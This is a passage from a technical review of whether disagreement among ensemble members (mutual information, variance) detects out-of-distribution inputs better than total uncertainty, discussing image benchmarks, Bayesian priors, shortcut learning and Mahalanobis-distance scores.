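| Single-network entropy | 85.98 | 62.12 | 89.64 | 59.22 |
| Total uncertainty | 88.21 | 57.97 | 91.05 | 57.19 |
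| Average member entropy | 88.07 | 57.48 | 91.67 | 52.31 |
| MI | 83.46 | 78.84 | 81.97 | 90.05 |
| Single-network energy | 88.56 | 47.71 | 90.78 | 46.18 |
| Averaged energy | 90.16 | 43.38 | 92.43 | 40.14 |

MI's mean AUROC of 83.5% is far above chance, but even a single network's entropy does better, with a fifth of the compute.

MI compares much worse on FPR@95. On iNaturalist, it accepts 90% of the OOD images, while a single network's entropy accepts 59%. Guessing would accept 95%, so MI is barely better than chance on this measure, despite an AUROC of 82%. Most of the OOD images have a higher MI than a typical familiar image, but only 10% exceed the threshold, which is set so that 5% of familiar images exceed it. Xia and Bouganis attribute the weakness to OOD images on which every ensemble member is unsure, which keeps MI low.

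The gap varies by dataset. On the ImageNet classes that resemble the trained ones, MI has an AUROC of 77.9% and a single network's entropy averages 78.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between single networks. MI performs best on ImageNet-O, whose images make the ensemble members overconfident. Xia and Bouganis tested only one ensemble of one network design, so small differences between the ensemble scores may be noise. But on iNaturalist, MI is about 31 points worse, while single networks vary by only a few points. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, who favour measuring disagreement, had already reported in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) that MI did worse on ImageNet.

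The means give little sign that MI is useful as part of total uncertainty, because total uncertainty and average member entropy differ by only 0.14 points in AUROC and half a point in FPR@95. On iNaturalist, adding MI to average member entropy makes detection worse, raising FPR@95 from 52.3% to 57.2%. Both metrics also get slightly worse on the two sets of everyday objects and the similar ImageNet classes. The published means imply that adding MI helps a little on the other five sets, where the average AUROC is 89.4% for total uncertainty and 88.9% for average member entropy.

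Xia and Bouganis also compared the MI of familiar and OOD images that had the same average member entropy. The distribution of MI was similar for familiar images and two of the OOD sets they plotted. MI was slightly higher for textures, where total uncertainty also detects OOD images better than average member entropy does. They found that MI varies much less than average member entropy, so it has little effect on total uncertainty, which is the sum of the two. These plots are therefore more informative about how useful MI is for detection than a comparison of total uncertainty with average member entropy.

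### Why an ensemble still beats one network

Both total uncertainty and average member entropy detect OOD images better than a single network's entropy. If disagreement among the five networks doesn't explain the improvement, averaging might. Xia and Bouganis propose that each network is a separate detector that makes its own mistakes, and that averaging the detectors cancels some of those mistakes.

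For example, suppose two networks each estimate the probability that an image is OOD, and both give a familiar image 0.5. One network gives an unfamiliar bird 0.9 and an unfamiliar tool 0.3, and the other gives the bird 0.3 and the tool 0.9. Each network ranks one unfamiliar image below the familiar one, so each has an AUROC of 50%. Averaging their outputs gives 0.6 for both unfamiliar images and 0.5 for the familiar one, which raises the AUROC to 100%.

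Xia and Bouganis make the argument more formal by converting member $m$'s uncertainty score into a probability, with constants $a$ and $b$ that keep the result between 0 and 1:

$$P_m(\text{OOD}\,|\,x) = a\,U_m(x) + b$$

Because this conversion is a straight line, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the probabilities. Let $s$ be the correct answer for an image, either OOD or in-distribution. The log loss of a detector is $-\ln P(s\,|\,x)$, which is large when it gives the correct answer a low probability. The function $-\ln$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality gives

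$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m(s\,|\,x)\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m -\ln P_m(s\,|\,x).$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average loss of the separate detectors. For the bird, the two networks have losses of 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. The two sides are equal only if all members give the same probability.

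This account still depends on differences between ensemble members, which make the average prediction more accurate because the members err on different images. But how much they disagree on a particular image doesn't have to indicate whether that image is unfamiliar, so diversity can improve an ensemble even when disagreement is a poor detection score.

The inequality is only a partial explanation. It compares the averaged detector with the average member, so a single good member may still beat the averaged detector. It also concerns log loss, and a lower log loss doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the images, which AUROC and FPR@95 depend on. The size of the improvement depends on how much the members' detection errors differ, and Xia and Bouganis infer this difference from the results without measuring it directly.

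They do test one consequence of the account. If an ensemble is just a group of detectors, averaging should also improve a detector that has nothing to do with entropy. They use the energy score. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a number $v_k$ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p(k) = e^{v_k}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. The energy score uses the denominator:

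$$U(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{v_k}$$

Large logits give a low energy, which indicates a familiar input. Entropy doesn't reflect the overall size of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits (10, 0) and (2, −8) give the same probabilities and so the same entropy, but their energies are about −10 and −2, so the second input is scored as much less familiar.

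Averaging the energies of the five networks raises the mean AUROC from 88.6% to 90.2% and lowers FPR@95 from 47.7% to 43.4%. The averaged score does not measure how much the networks differ on an image, so this improvement supports the binary-detector account. Even one network with the energy score has a slightly higher mean AUROC than the total uncertainty of all five, and its FPR@95 is ten points lower. However, total uncertainty does better on the ImageNet classes that resemble the trained ones, with an AUROC of 79.7% compared with 77.6% for averaged energy.

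### New photographs of the same things

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement gives any information about shift beyond the members' average uncertainty. They trained ensembles of five networks each, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and three designs on ImageNet. Their test sets with the same classes as the training data were corrupted images, the new collections CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and CINIC-10, which takes images of the CIFAR-10 classes from ImageNet. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' predictions, and average uncertainty by the matching measure instead of entropy.

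The members generally disagree more on the shifted images, as measured by variance, but they are also individually less certain about those images. To separate the two effects, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, and found very similar distributions of variance. They also used a regression to estimate the expected variance at each level of average uncertainty, and the curves for familiar and shifted images nearly coincided. In every case, the difference was only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

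So the shifted sets seem to have more disagreement mainly because they contain more images that are hard for all the members, as in the earlier hypothetical example with easy and hard inputs. Familiar images that are equally hard produce about as much disagreement. This is partly arithmetic, because variance, like MI, has to be small when average uncertainty is very high. But at moderate levels of uncertainty, shifted images could show much more disagreement than familiar ones, and they show hardly any more.

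This result may be due to deep ensembles rather than to a flaw in the idea that missing knowledge should show up as disagreement. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference, which averages over every model in proportion to how well it fits the data and the prior, gives higher variance on shifted inputs after accounting for noise in the observations. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not a representative sample of the models that Bayesian inference averages over. They limit their conclusion to large neural networks and say it may not apply to other ensembles, such as random forests.

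#### What the variance measures instead

Variance has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on shift. The Brier score of a prediction is its squared distance from the correct answer, $\sum_k (p(k) - t_k)^2$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. For any image and any correct label,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{Brier}(p_m)}_{\text{average member}} - \underbrace{\text{Brier}(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}_m\,[p_m(k)]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

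If the first class is correct, the earlier pair of members, which predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), have Brier scores of 0.0002 and 1.9602, an average of 0.9802. The ensemble predicts (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5. The improvement is 0.4802, which equals the variance, and it would be the same if the second class were correct. Averaging the networks' predictions therefore helps a lot on images with high variance.

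Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network helps on the same images as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network with nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. When they replaced the ResNet-18s with VGG-11s, an older and simpler design, the correlation was 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10.

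These correlations can mislead because both improvements are measured against the same small network. If that network does badly on an image, almost any other model will improve on it, which is enough to make the two improvements correlate. The comparison with suitable controls is therefore more informative than the 0.81. Abe and colleagues found that the improvements from the ensemble and the wider network were about as similar as those from two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. The ensemble therefore doesn't seem to offer any improvement on these images that a larger network can't.

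The same study also tests whether an ensemble's diversity keeps it accurate when the data change. A single network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles against 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks and found that the ensembles followed the same trend, so they were more accurate on shifted images only to the extent that they were more accurate on familiar ones. This finding is about accuracy, and a network may lose accuracy on shifted images whether or not its uncertainty flags them.

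### What equal disagreement implies for the best detector

The comparison at equal average uncertainty has a precise consequence. Let $u$ be the members' average uncertainty on an input and $d$ their disagreement. The strongest evidence that $u$ and $d$ can provide about shift is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that pair of values is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones:

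$$\Lambda(u,d) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u,d)}{p_{\text{in}}(u,d)} = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u)}{p_{\text{in}}(u)} \times \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(d\,|\,u)}{p_{\text{in}}(d\,|\,u)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best detector based on $u$ and $d$ flags the inputs with the highest $\Lambda$. No other such detector catches more OOD inputs while mistakenly rejecting the same share of familiar inputs, and none has a higher AUROC.

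Now suppose that disagreement has the same distribution on familiar and OOD inputs whenever average uncertainty is equal. Then $p_{\text{OOD}}(d\,|\,u) = p_{\text{in}}(d\,|\,u)$, the last fraction is 1, and

$$\Lambda(u,d) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u)}{p_{\text{in}}(u)}.$$

Disagreement has dropped out of the ratio, so it cannot improve the best detector, no matter how cleverly someone combines it with average uncertainty.

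In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, half of the familiar inputs are hard and 90% of the shifted ones are, so a hard input is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times as common in the shifted data. Suppose that 30% of the hard inputs in each group have especially high disagreement. These make up 15% of all familiar inputs and 27% of all shifted inputs, so they are also $0.27/0.15 = 1.8$ times as common in the shifted data. High disagreement therefore gives the detector no evidence of shift beyond the fact that the input is hard.

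The conclusion is strong, but it depends on the whole distribution of disagreement being the same, not just the average. If shifted inputs had both more very low values and more very high ones, a detector could use those extremes even if the averages were equal. Abe and colleagues compare the distributions as well as the averages and find them very similar rather than identical, so disagreement might add a little. It might add more on a different kind of shift. The argument also covers only one measure of disagreement and one of average uncertainty, so a detector that used the members' full predictions could find information that neither measure captures.

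The best detector uses the likelihood ratio of average member entropy, which is different from flagging inputs where that entropy is high. Suppose that familiar inputs have an average member entropy of 0.6 and an MI of 0.05, and OOD inputs have an average member entropy of 0.3 and an MI of 0.2. Suppose also that inputs with the same average member entropy always have the same MI, whichever group they come from. Total uncertainty is then 0.65 on familiar inputs and 0.5 on OOD ones, so it ranks every pair of a familiar and an OOD input the wrong way round. MI ranks every pair correctly, but it adds nothing here because flagging inputs with *low* average member entropy would work just as well.

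This example resembles the translation results for French text, where the models are too confident and total uncertainty detects the shift worse than chance. MI could beat total uncertainty there even if it added nothing to the best possible use of average member entropy. But that use requires knowing in advance whether a shift will make the models more or less confident, so a score that rises in both cases would still be useful.

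### Two papers behind one citation

Fathullah and colleagues cite the two image studies together, but the studies mainly test different claims. Xia and Bouganis test whether disagreement detects shift better than total uncertainty, while Abe and colleagues test whether disagreement adds anything to average uncertainty. Neither study contradicts the weakest claim, that disagreement detects shift better than chance. The studies overlap only in their plots of disagreement at equal average uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis note the resemblance but say that Abe and colleagues framed the problem differently and reached different conclusions.

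The papers have different practical implications, which are easy to miss when they are cited together. If disagreement is merely a worse score than total uncertainty, someone who already has an ensemble can switch to total uncertainty without more training. If disagreement adds nothing to average uncertainty, there is less reason to train an ensemble for detection, and the computation may be better used on a larger single network or a better score.

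### Disagreement in a larger benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split between data and knowledge uncertainty on a much wider range of methods. Twelve of their nineteen methods produce a spread of predictions for each image, from which both average member entropy and MI can be calculated. These twelve include deep ensembles, dropout, and ensembles that save compute by sharing most of one network.

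Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two measures rank images in much the same order. If the measures captured different kinds of uncertainty, an image could easily be high on one and low on the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, so the networks know less about them. But using a different decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this inevitable correlation at no more than 0.45, so most of the overlap seems to come from the measures themselves.

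Mucsányi and colleagues tested detection on a mix of ordinary ImageNet images and an equal number of corrupted ones. The corrupted images came from the same classes, but the corruption was strong enough to reduce the networks' accuracy by 27%. Average member entropy detected them better than MI in almost every case. With dropout, measures of disagreement worked about as well as the alternatives under mild corruption but did worse than them as the corruption became more severe. Among the methods that produce a spread of predictions, the best was a shallow ensemble, which is one network with several output layers. It did no better than an ordinary network when scored by MI instead of by its best-performing measure.

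These results show that disagreement is also the weaker detector for corrupted images of familiar classes, as it was for new classes. They are stronger evidence against disagreement than the comparison with total uncertainty, because average member entropy performs better without including disagreement at all.

Another of their experiments shows why it is hard to interpret either measure by its label. They trained deep ensembles on 10% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. Average MI on the test images fell by about three quarters, from 0.161 to 0.037, as a measure of missing knowledge should when the networks have more training data. But average member entropy also fell by almost two thirds, from 0.235 to 0.084. A pure measure of data uncertainty would have stayed the same, because the test images were no less ambiguous than before. Average member entropy therefore also reflects a good deal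 of what the networks haven't learned, which may partly explain why it detects shift so well.

A detector designed to identify distribution shift did best on the moderately corrupted images. Like the encoder distance in translation, it measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. Deep and shallow ensembles did better at the next level of severity, and at the two highest levels the detector was worse than an ordinary network.

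### Would a different measure of disagreement do better?

Disagreement might fail to detect shift in images because MI measures it poorly. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) gives a general way to derive such measures from the expected loss of a prediction, or total risk. Total risk is the loss that would remain if the model predicted the true probabilities, plus the excess risk caused by its errors. The excess risk corresponds to knowledge uncertainty. With log loss, it is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. The true probabilities are unknown, so the ensemble has to approximate them.

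The same excess risk can be estimated in several ways. Treating each member in turn as the truth and the ensemble's average as the prediction gives MI. Treating the average as the truth and each member as a prediction gives RMI. Using members for both gives EPKL. The derivation does not imply that any of them is the best detector. Other loss functions lead to further measures, including the variance that Abe and colleagues use.

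Xia and Bouganis test only MI, so their results don't show whether RMI would do better on the same images. Mucsányi and colleagues include a measure with the same order of arguments as RMI, although it uses a different kind of average as the centre. With one of their methods, which places a probabilistic model on the last layer of a network, this measure and MI both did notably worse than average member entropy. Reversing the divergence therefore did not make disagreement competitive, though this is only one method on one kind of shift.

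Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, compared three measures of disagreement, each based on a different loss function: MI, the variance, and a measure based on the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is correct. The zero-one measure ignores any differences between members that agree on the most likely class. Hofman et al. trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and used three sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

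| OOD images | MI | Variance | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other small images) | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

Hofman and colleagues say that these results confirm that MI performs best for OOD detection. MI was the best of the three measures of disagreement they compared, but they did not include total uncertainty or average member entropy, so the results do not refute Xia and Bouganis. The AUROC values again support the weakest claim, and they are close to the mean that Xia and Bouganis report for MI on larger images.

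In these CIFAR-10 results, MI and variance differ by at most one point, so it hardly matters that the two 2022 studies use different measures. The choice can matter a great deal elsewhere. When Hofman and colleagues applied dropout to the final layer of a pre-trained ImageNet network, the AUROC for separating ImageNet from house numbers was 96.9% with MI and 58.0% with variance. So if variance fails on one dataset, that is only weak evidence against MI.

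The same paper gives a theoretical reason to use different scores for different tasks. In selective prediction, a model withholds its least reliable answers to minimise the loss on the rest. It should ideally withhold the answers with the highest expected loss first. If we assume the ensemble's beliefs are correct, an answer's expected loss is its total uncertainty. This fits the translation results, where total uncertainty was better at finding bad outputs. Hofman and colleagues have no comparable proof for OOD detection, so the case for MI there depends on experiments.

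### Where disagreement does win

MI does beat total uncertainty in some classification tests. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares the two on networks trained on CIFAR-100, including deep ensembles, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and concludes that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection. It also finds that the probability of the most likely class works better than MI for choosing which predictions on familiar images to withhold, which fits the argument from expected loss.

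This result comes from one pair of datasets, both of very small images, and may not generalise. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all their combinations of methods and scores by how well they detected corrupted images, once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.37. MI can therefore win on small images and lose on ImageNet photographs, and neither result predicts the other very well.

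Disagreement can also help decide which predictions to keep after the data have shifted. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests this by training ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and discarding the shifted images with the highest uncertainty until accuracy on the rest is good enough. Bregman information, a measure of the spread among the networks' predictions, reaches that accuracy with fewer discarded images than ordinary confidence scores do.

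That result seems to conflict with the argument for total uncertainty in selective prediction. On familiar images, Mucsányi and colleagues found that measures of disagreement were among the worst ways to spot a deep ensemble's mistakes. The apparent conflict may arise because the argument assumes the ensemble's predicted probabilities are correct, and they are less reliable on shifted images. Either way, choosing which shifted images to discard is a different task from telling shifted images from familiar ones.

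The clearest numbers in favour of MI come from medical records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trains five networks on 44 measurements from intensive-care patients and uses newborns as the OOD group. MI has an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 75.0% for the variance of the networks' predictions and 70.1% for a score based on the probability of the most likely class. The experiment uses a single ensemble, so we can't tell how much the five-point advantage would vary with retraining. But these networks are ordinary classifiers that produce one label at a time, so the advantage of measuring disagreement between networks is not confined to models that generate sentences.

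## The view that missing knowledge and distribution shift are different things

Ensemble disagreement detects OOD inputs better than total uncertainty does on French text, but worse in the large ImageNet test. Some researchers see no reason to expect more consistent results, because disagreement reflects uncertainty about which label is right and won't necessarily be higher when the input comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against nearly every detector built on a classifier, including ensembles.

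### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier learns $p(y\,|\,x)$, the probability of each label for a given input. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on $p(x)$, how common such inputs are in the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that ordinary training rewards accurate label probabilities only on inputs drawn from $p(x)$, so it does not control the network's uncertainty on other inputs.

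All plausible models can make the same correct prediction for an input very unlike the data. Suppose someone knows that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and measures a stretch of exactly 2 cm under 1 kg. Every model that fits this knowledge and this measurement correctly predicts 20 cm under 10 kg, even though the data contain nothing like a 10 kg weight.

Plausible models can also disagree on an in-distribution input. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on photographs of 2,000 patients, two of whom have a rare skin condition. The next patient with that condition comes from the same population, so the photograph is in-distribution. But two examples are compatible with many models, which may classify the new photograph differently. A shift detector that flags high disagreement would get both cases wrong, even if it measured missing knowledge perfectly.

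Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks. The features that separate cars from trucks need not separate either from dogs. An ensemble would do no better if all its members relied on the same features, because they would agree on the wrong label.

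Their main example of uncertainty on familiar inputs is weaker evidence against using disagreement to detect shift. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks are unusually uncertain about these photographs, and common uncertainty scores separate them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. But these scores come from single networks, and the uncertainty is data uncertainty, which MI is meant to exclude. The patient with the rare condition is a stronger objection to MI because the models do lack knowledge about that case.

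### Whether exact Bayesian inference must flag unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement may miss a shift because a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian inference poorly, as Abe and colleagues conclude. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that whether exact inference would do better depends on the prior.

Their simplest case has only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which give different outputs for every input. Once the data show that $g$ is correct, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. Neural networks can represent vastly more functions, but disagreement can detect shift only if the functions that fit the data differ away from the data, and the prior determines how much weight such functions get.

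D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how closely a function's values at two inputs vary together. Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process is exact for regression with Gaussian noise, and some neural networks turn into Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide. At a new input $x_*$, the functions that remain plausible disagree with variance

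$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i).$$

The first term is the disagreement before any training. The second is how much of it the training inputs $x_i$ remove, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and on $x_*$.

A common choice is the RBF kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets how far a training point's influence reaches. The first term is then 1 everywhere, and each training point reduces disagreement only nearby. With a single noise-free training point and $\ell = 1$, the variance is 0 at that point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and above 0.999 at a distance of 3. Disagreement is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which makes it suitable for detecting distribution shift.

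The spring corresponds to a different kernel, $k(x,x') = x\,x'$, which allows only straight lines through the origin. One noise-free measurement at $x_1$ leaves a variance of $x_*^2 - (x_*x_1)^2/x_1^2 = 0$ at every $x_*$, however far from $x_1$. Both calculations use exact Bayesian inference and differ only in the prior. Abe and colleagues' finding that exact inference gives higher variance on shifted inputs may therefore hold for many priors but cannot hold for all.

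Ordinary networks use the ReLU activation function, whose kernel does not depend on distance alone. D'Angelo and Henning tested ReLU networks on points that form two concentric rings in a plane. The plausible networks did not disagree strongly in the gap between the rings or in the centre, although neither region contains data. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones. On a simpler dataset of two clusters, replacing ReLU with a cosine function made disagreement follow the data almost as it does with the RBF kernel.

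A prior that produces disagreement far from the data can make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a sine wave from 35 noisy points. A prior that allows only periodic functions gave a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out points, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But periodic functions that agree on the observed range also agree beyond it, so the periodic prior gave less warning when an input was outside the training range. Li and colleagues make a related point about same-class shift. Designers build image networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture, so using those answers to detect such changes works against the design.

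Disagreement detects OOD inputs much better in their image experiments than in their plots of rings and clusters. In each image experiment, they applied exact inference to 1,000 training images from two classes of handwritten digits, and used the other eight digits and pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC of disagreement in per cent.

| Prior | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
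| RBF kernel, $\ell = 1$ | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF kernel, $\ell = 5$ | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF kernel, $\ell = 10$ | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU network, one layer | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The ReLU prior, which did badly on the two-dimensional problems, does about as well here as the best RBF kernels. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that 1,000 images are too few to cover a space of 784 pixels, and that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of image similarity. The two-dimensional plots therefore show that Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection, but they are a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar images. Small grey digits are also an easy test, so the high scores may not carry over to photographs.

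### What happens to disagreement as the training data grow

Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement cannot be a measure of unfamiliarity. With unlimited in-distribution data, Bayesian inference would leave no uncertainty about the model's parameters, so all disagreement would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer that classifies images as airplanes, dogs or trucks, using features that a network had already learned from ImageNet. As the training set grew, the plausible versions of the layer became more alike and detection got worse, approaching that of a single non-Bayesian network.

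The argument depends on the data determining every parameter, which is plausible for one linear layer on fixed features but less so for a whole network. D'Angelo and Henning note that even unlimited data may not remove disagreement in regions where the task never produces inputs. A flexible model could then be certain about all familiar inputs and still allow many possible answers for unfamiliar ones. More data might even improve detection, if disagreement falls faster on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that MI fell as the training set grew, but they measured it only on familiar images, so their result doesn't show whether detection improves or worsens.

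This reply complicates the usual terminology. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that if no amount of data from the task can remove the disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, it is unclear whether that disagreement counts as knowledge uncertainty. The disagreement most useful for detection may therefore fall outside the definition people use to justify relying on it.

### When the members share a shortcut

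A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, a network can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. An ensemble whose members all do this will confidently agree that a horse on grass is a cow. Starting the members from different random weights may not prevent this, because the shortcut is an easy way for every member to reduce its training error.

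Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, accept that ensemble members can agree on a shared shortcut, but in their experiments the members mostly disagreed. They sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. As a shortcut, they either coloured the images red, green or blue according to class or added a single coloured pixel in the corner. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested the ensembles on ordinary zeros, which none of the networks had seen.

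When colour marked the class in all or nearly all of the training images, the members usually made confident, conflicting predictions on the zeros, and MI came close to its maximum. The coloured pixel had a weaker effect. Without a shortcut, MI on the zeros varied widely, and the members rarely disagreed completely. The published plots cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, so they exaggerate how much the members disagree on a typical zero. Ensembles of five gave a similar result for colour.

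Networks trained with the colour shortcut in every image had 41% accuracy on uncoloured digits from the three trained classes, compared with 97% for networks trained without the shortcut and 33% for guessing. The ensembles trained with the shortcut also showed high MI on some uncoloured images of familiar digits, so their high disagreement on the zeros was partly due to the missing colour, and not only to the new digit.

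The test zeros had no colour, which probably explains why the members disagreed. Without that cue, each network's answer depended on whatever else it had happened to learn. A red zero would be more like the horse on grass, and the networks would presumably all have placed it with the digits 1–3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that disagreement can reveal a missing shortcut, but it provides little evidence about shifted inputs that contain the misleading feature. When the coloured pixel had appeared in every training image, the members began to agree on the zeros again later in training, which suggests that they shared an error even without the colour.

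### Whether MI measures ignorance

Disagreement might also be the wrong measure of missing knowledge. In an earlier paper, Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of knowledge uncertainty should have and show that MI lacks several of them.

The most important requirement is that the measure should be highest when the model knows nothing. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. One observer has no idea about the bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Another is sure that the coin always lands the same way up, but doesn't know which way. The second observer knows far more about the coin, but mutual information (MI) is 0.69 nats for that observer, the maximum for two outcomes, and only 0.19 for the first. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict more than ignorance.

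They also argue that the measure should stay the same when the predictions move but their spread does not, whereas MI changes. If two members give a class probabilities of 79% and 99%, MI is 0.062 nats, about three times as high as for the earlier pair at 40% and 60%, although the gap is the same. This is defensible because a step from 79% to 99% removes most of the remaining doubt, while a step from 40% to 60% does not. But it means that MI does not depend only on how far apart the members are.

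Their objection to the additive split concerns the start of training, when the model knows nothing and both total uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal, subtraction leaves a data uncertainty of zero, even when the task is truly ambiguous. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Bickford Smith and colleagues, also criticises the split for treating distinct concepts as one.

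The same shift can be counted as data uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty, depending on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, both average member entropy and MI rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples many versions of a single trained network, the increase was almost entirely in MI. Neither model had seen an irregular polygon, so the difference came from the method and not from what was missing in the data.

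In a later paper, Wimmer and colleagues treat conflict and ignorance as two legitimate ideas of knowledge uncertainty that arise in different learning situations. The choice between them affects detection only if it changes how the inputs rank. A measure can define ignorance poorly and still score shifted inputs higher than familiar ones.

### Why a detector may not need the right definition

People who use disagreement as a detector can accept most of these criticisms. They only need disagreement to be higher on most of the shifted inputs they will meet than on familiar ones, even if it doesn't define unfamiliarity. In translation it often is higher, even on foreign text, where total uncertainty tends to be lower than on familiar text. In the handwritten digit experiment, disagreement also detected images of clothing with an AUROC of up to 99.5%, although the prior had no theoretical justification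 for the task.

But a correlation found on some test sets may not hold on others. The English–French ensemble detected French text well but did worse than chance on German, which nobody could have predicted from the French result. D'Angelo and Henning point out that OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution, so no collection of test sets can cover them. They propose searching for the inputs with the least disagreement and checking whether these resemble the training data. In the slices of image space they examined with a ReLU prior, the images with the least disagreement hardly looked like digits. A detector can therefore detect images of clothing very well and still accept many meaningless images.

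The distinction between missing knowledge and shift makes the conflicting results unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why disagreement works better in translation. It would fit the opposite results equally well, with MI doing better than other measures on photographs and worse on French text. Explaining the actual results requires looking at the tasks and at how the networks behave on them.

### Scores that measure unfamiliarity directly

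A detector can measure how unusual the input itself is instead of inferring unfamiliarity from the labels. The encoder distance in the translation experiments does this. For classifiers, a common version fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors, usually taken from the layer just before the output. It then scores an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class.

The drawback is that it ignores the prediction, so it would flag the 10 kg weight even though every model predicts the stretch correctly. It might also flag the patient with the rare condition, because rare inputs have low density even when they come from the training distribution. This may be acceptable if the goal is to reject unfamiliar inputs, but if the goal is to reject wrong answers, many correct ones would be lost too.

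The score also depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

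Even when a network has good features, it is hard to choose which ones to use for detection. Using networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from one set of new classes. This raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than ten points on average. But they needed examples of the OOD images to find those directions, and in the network they examined most closely, the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others.

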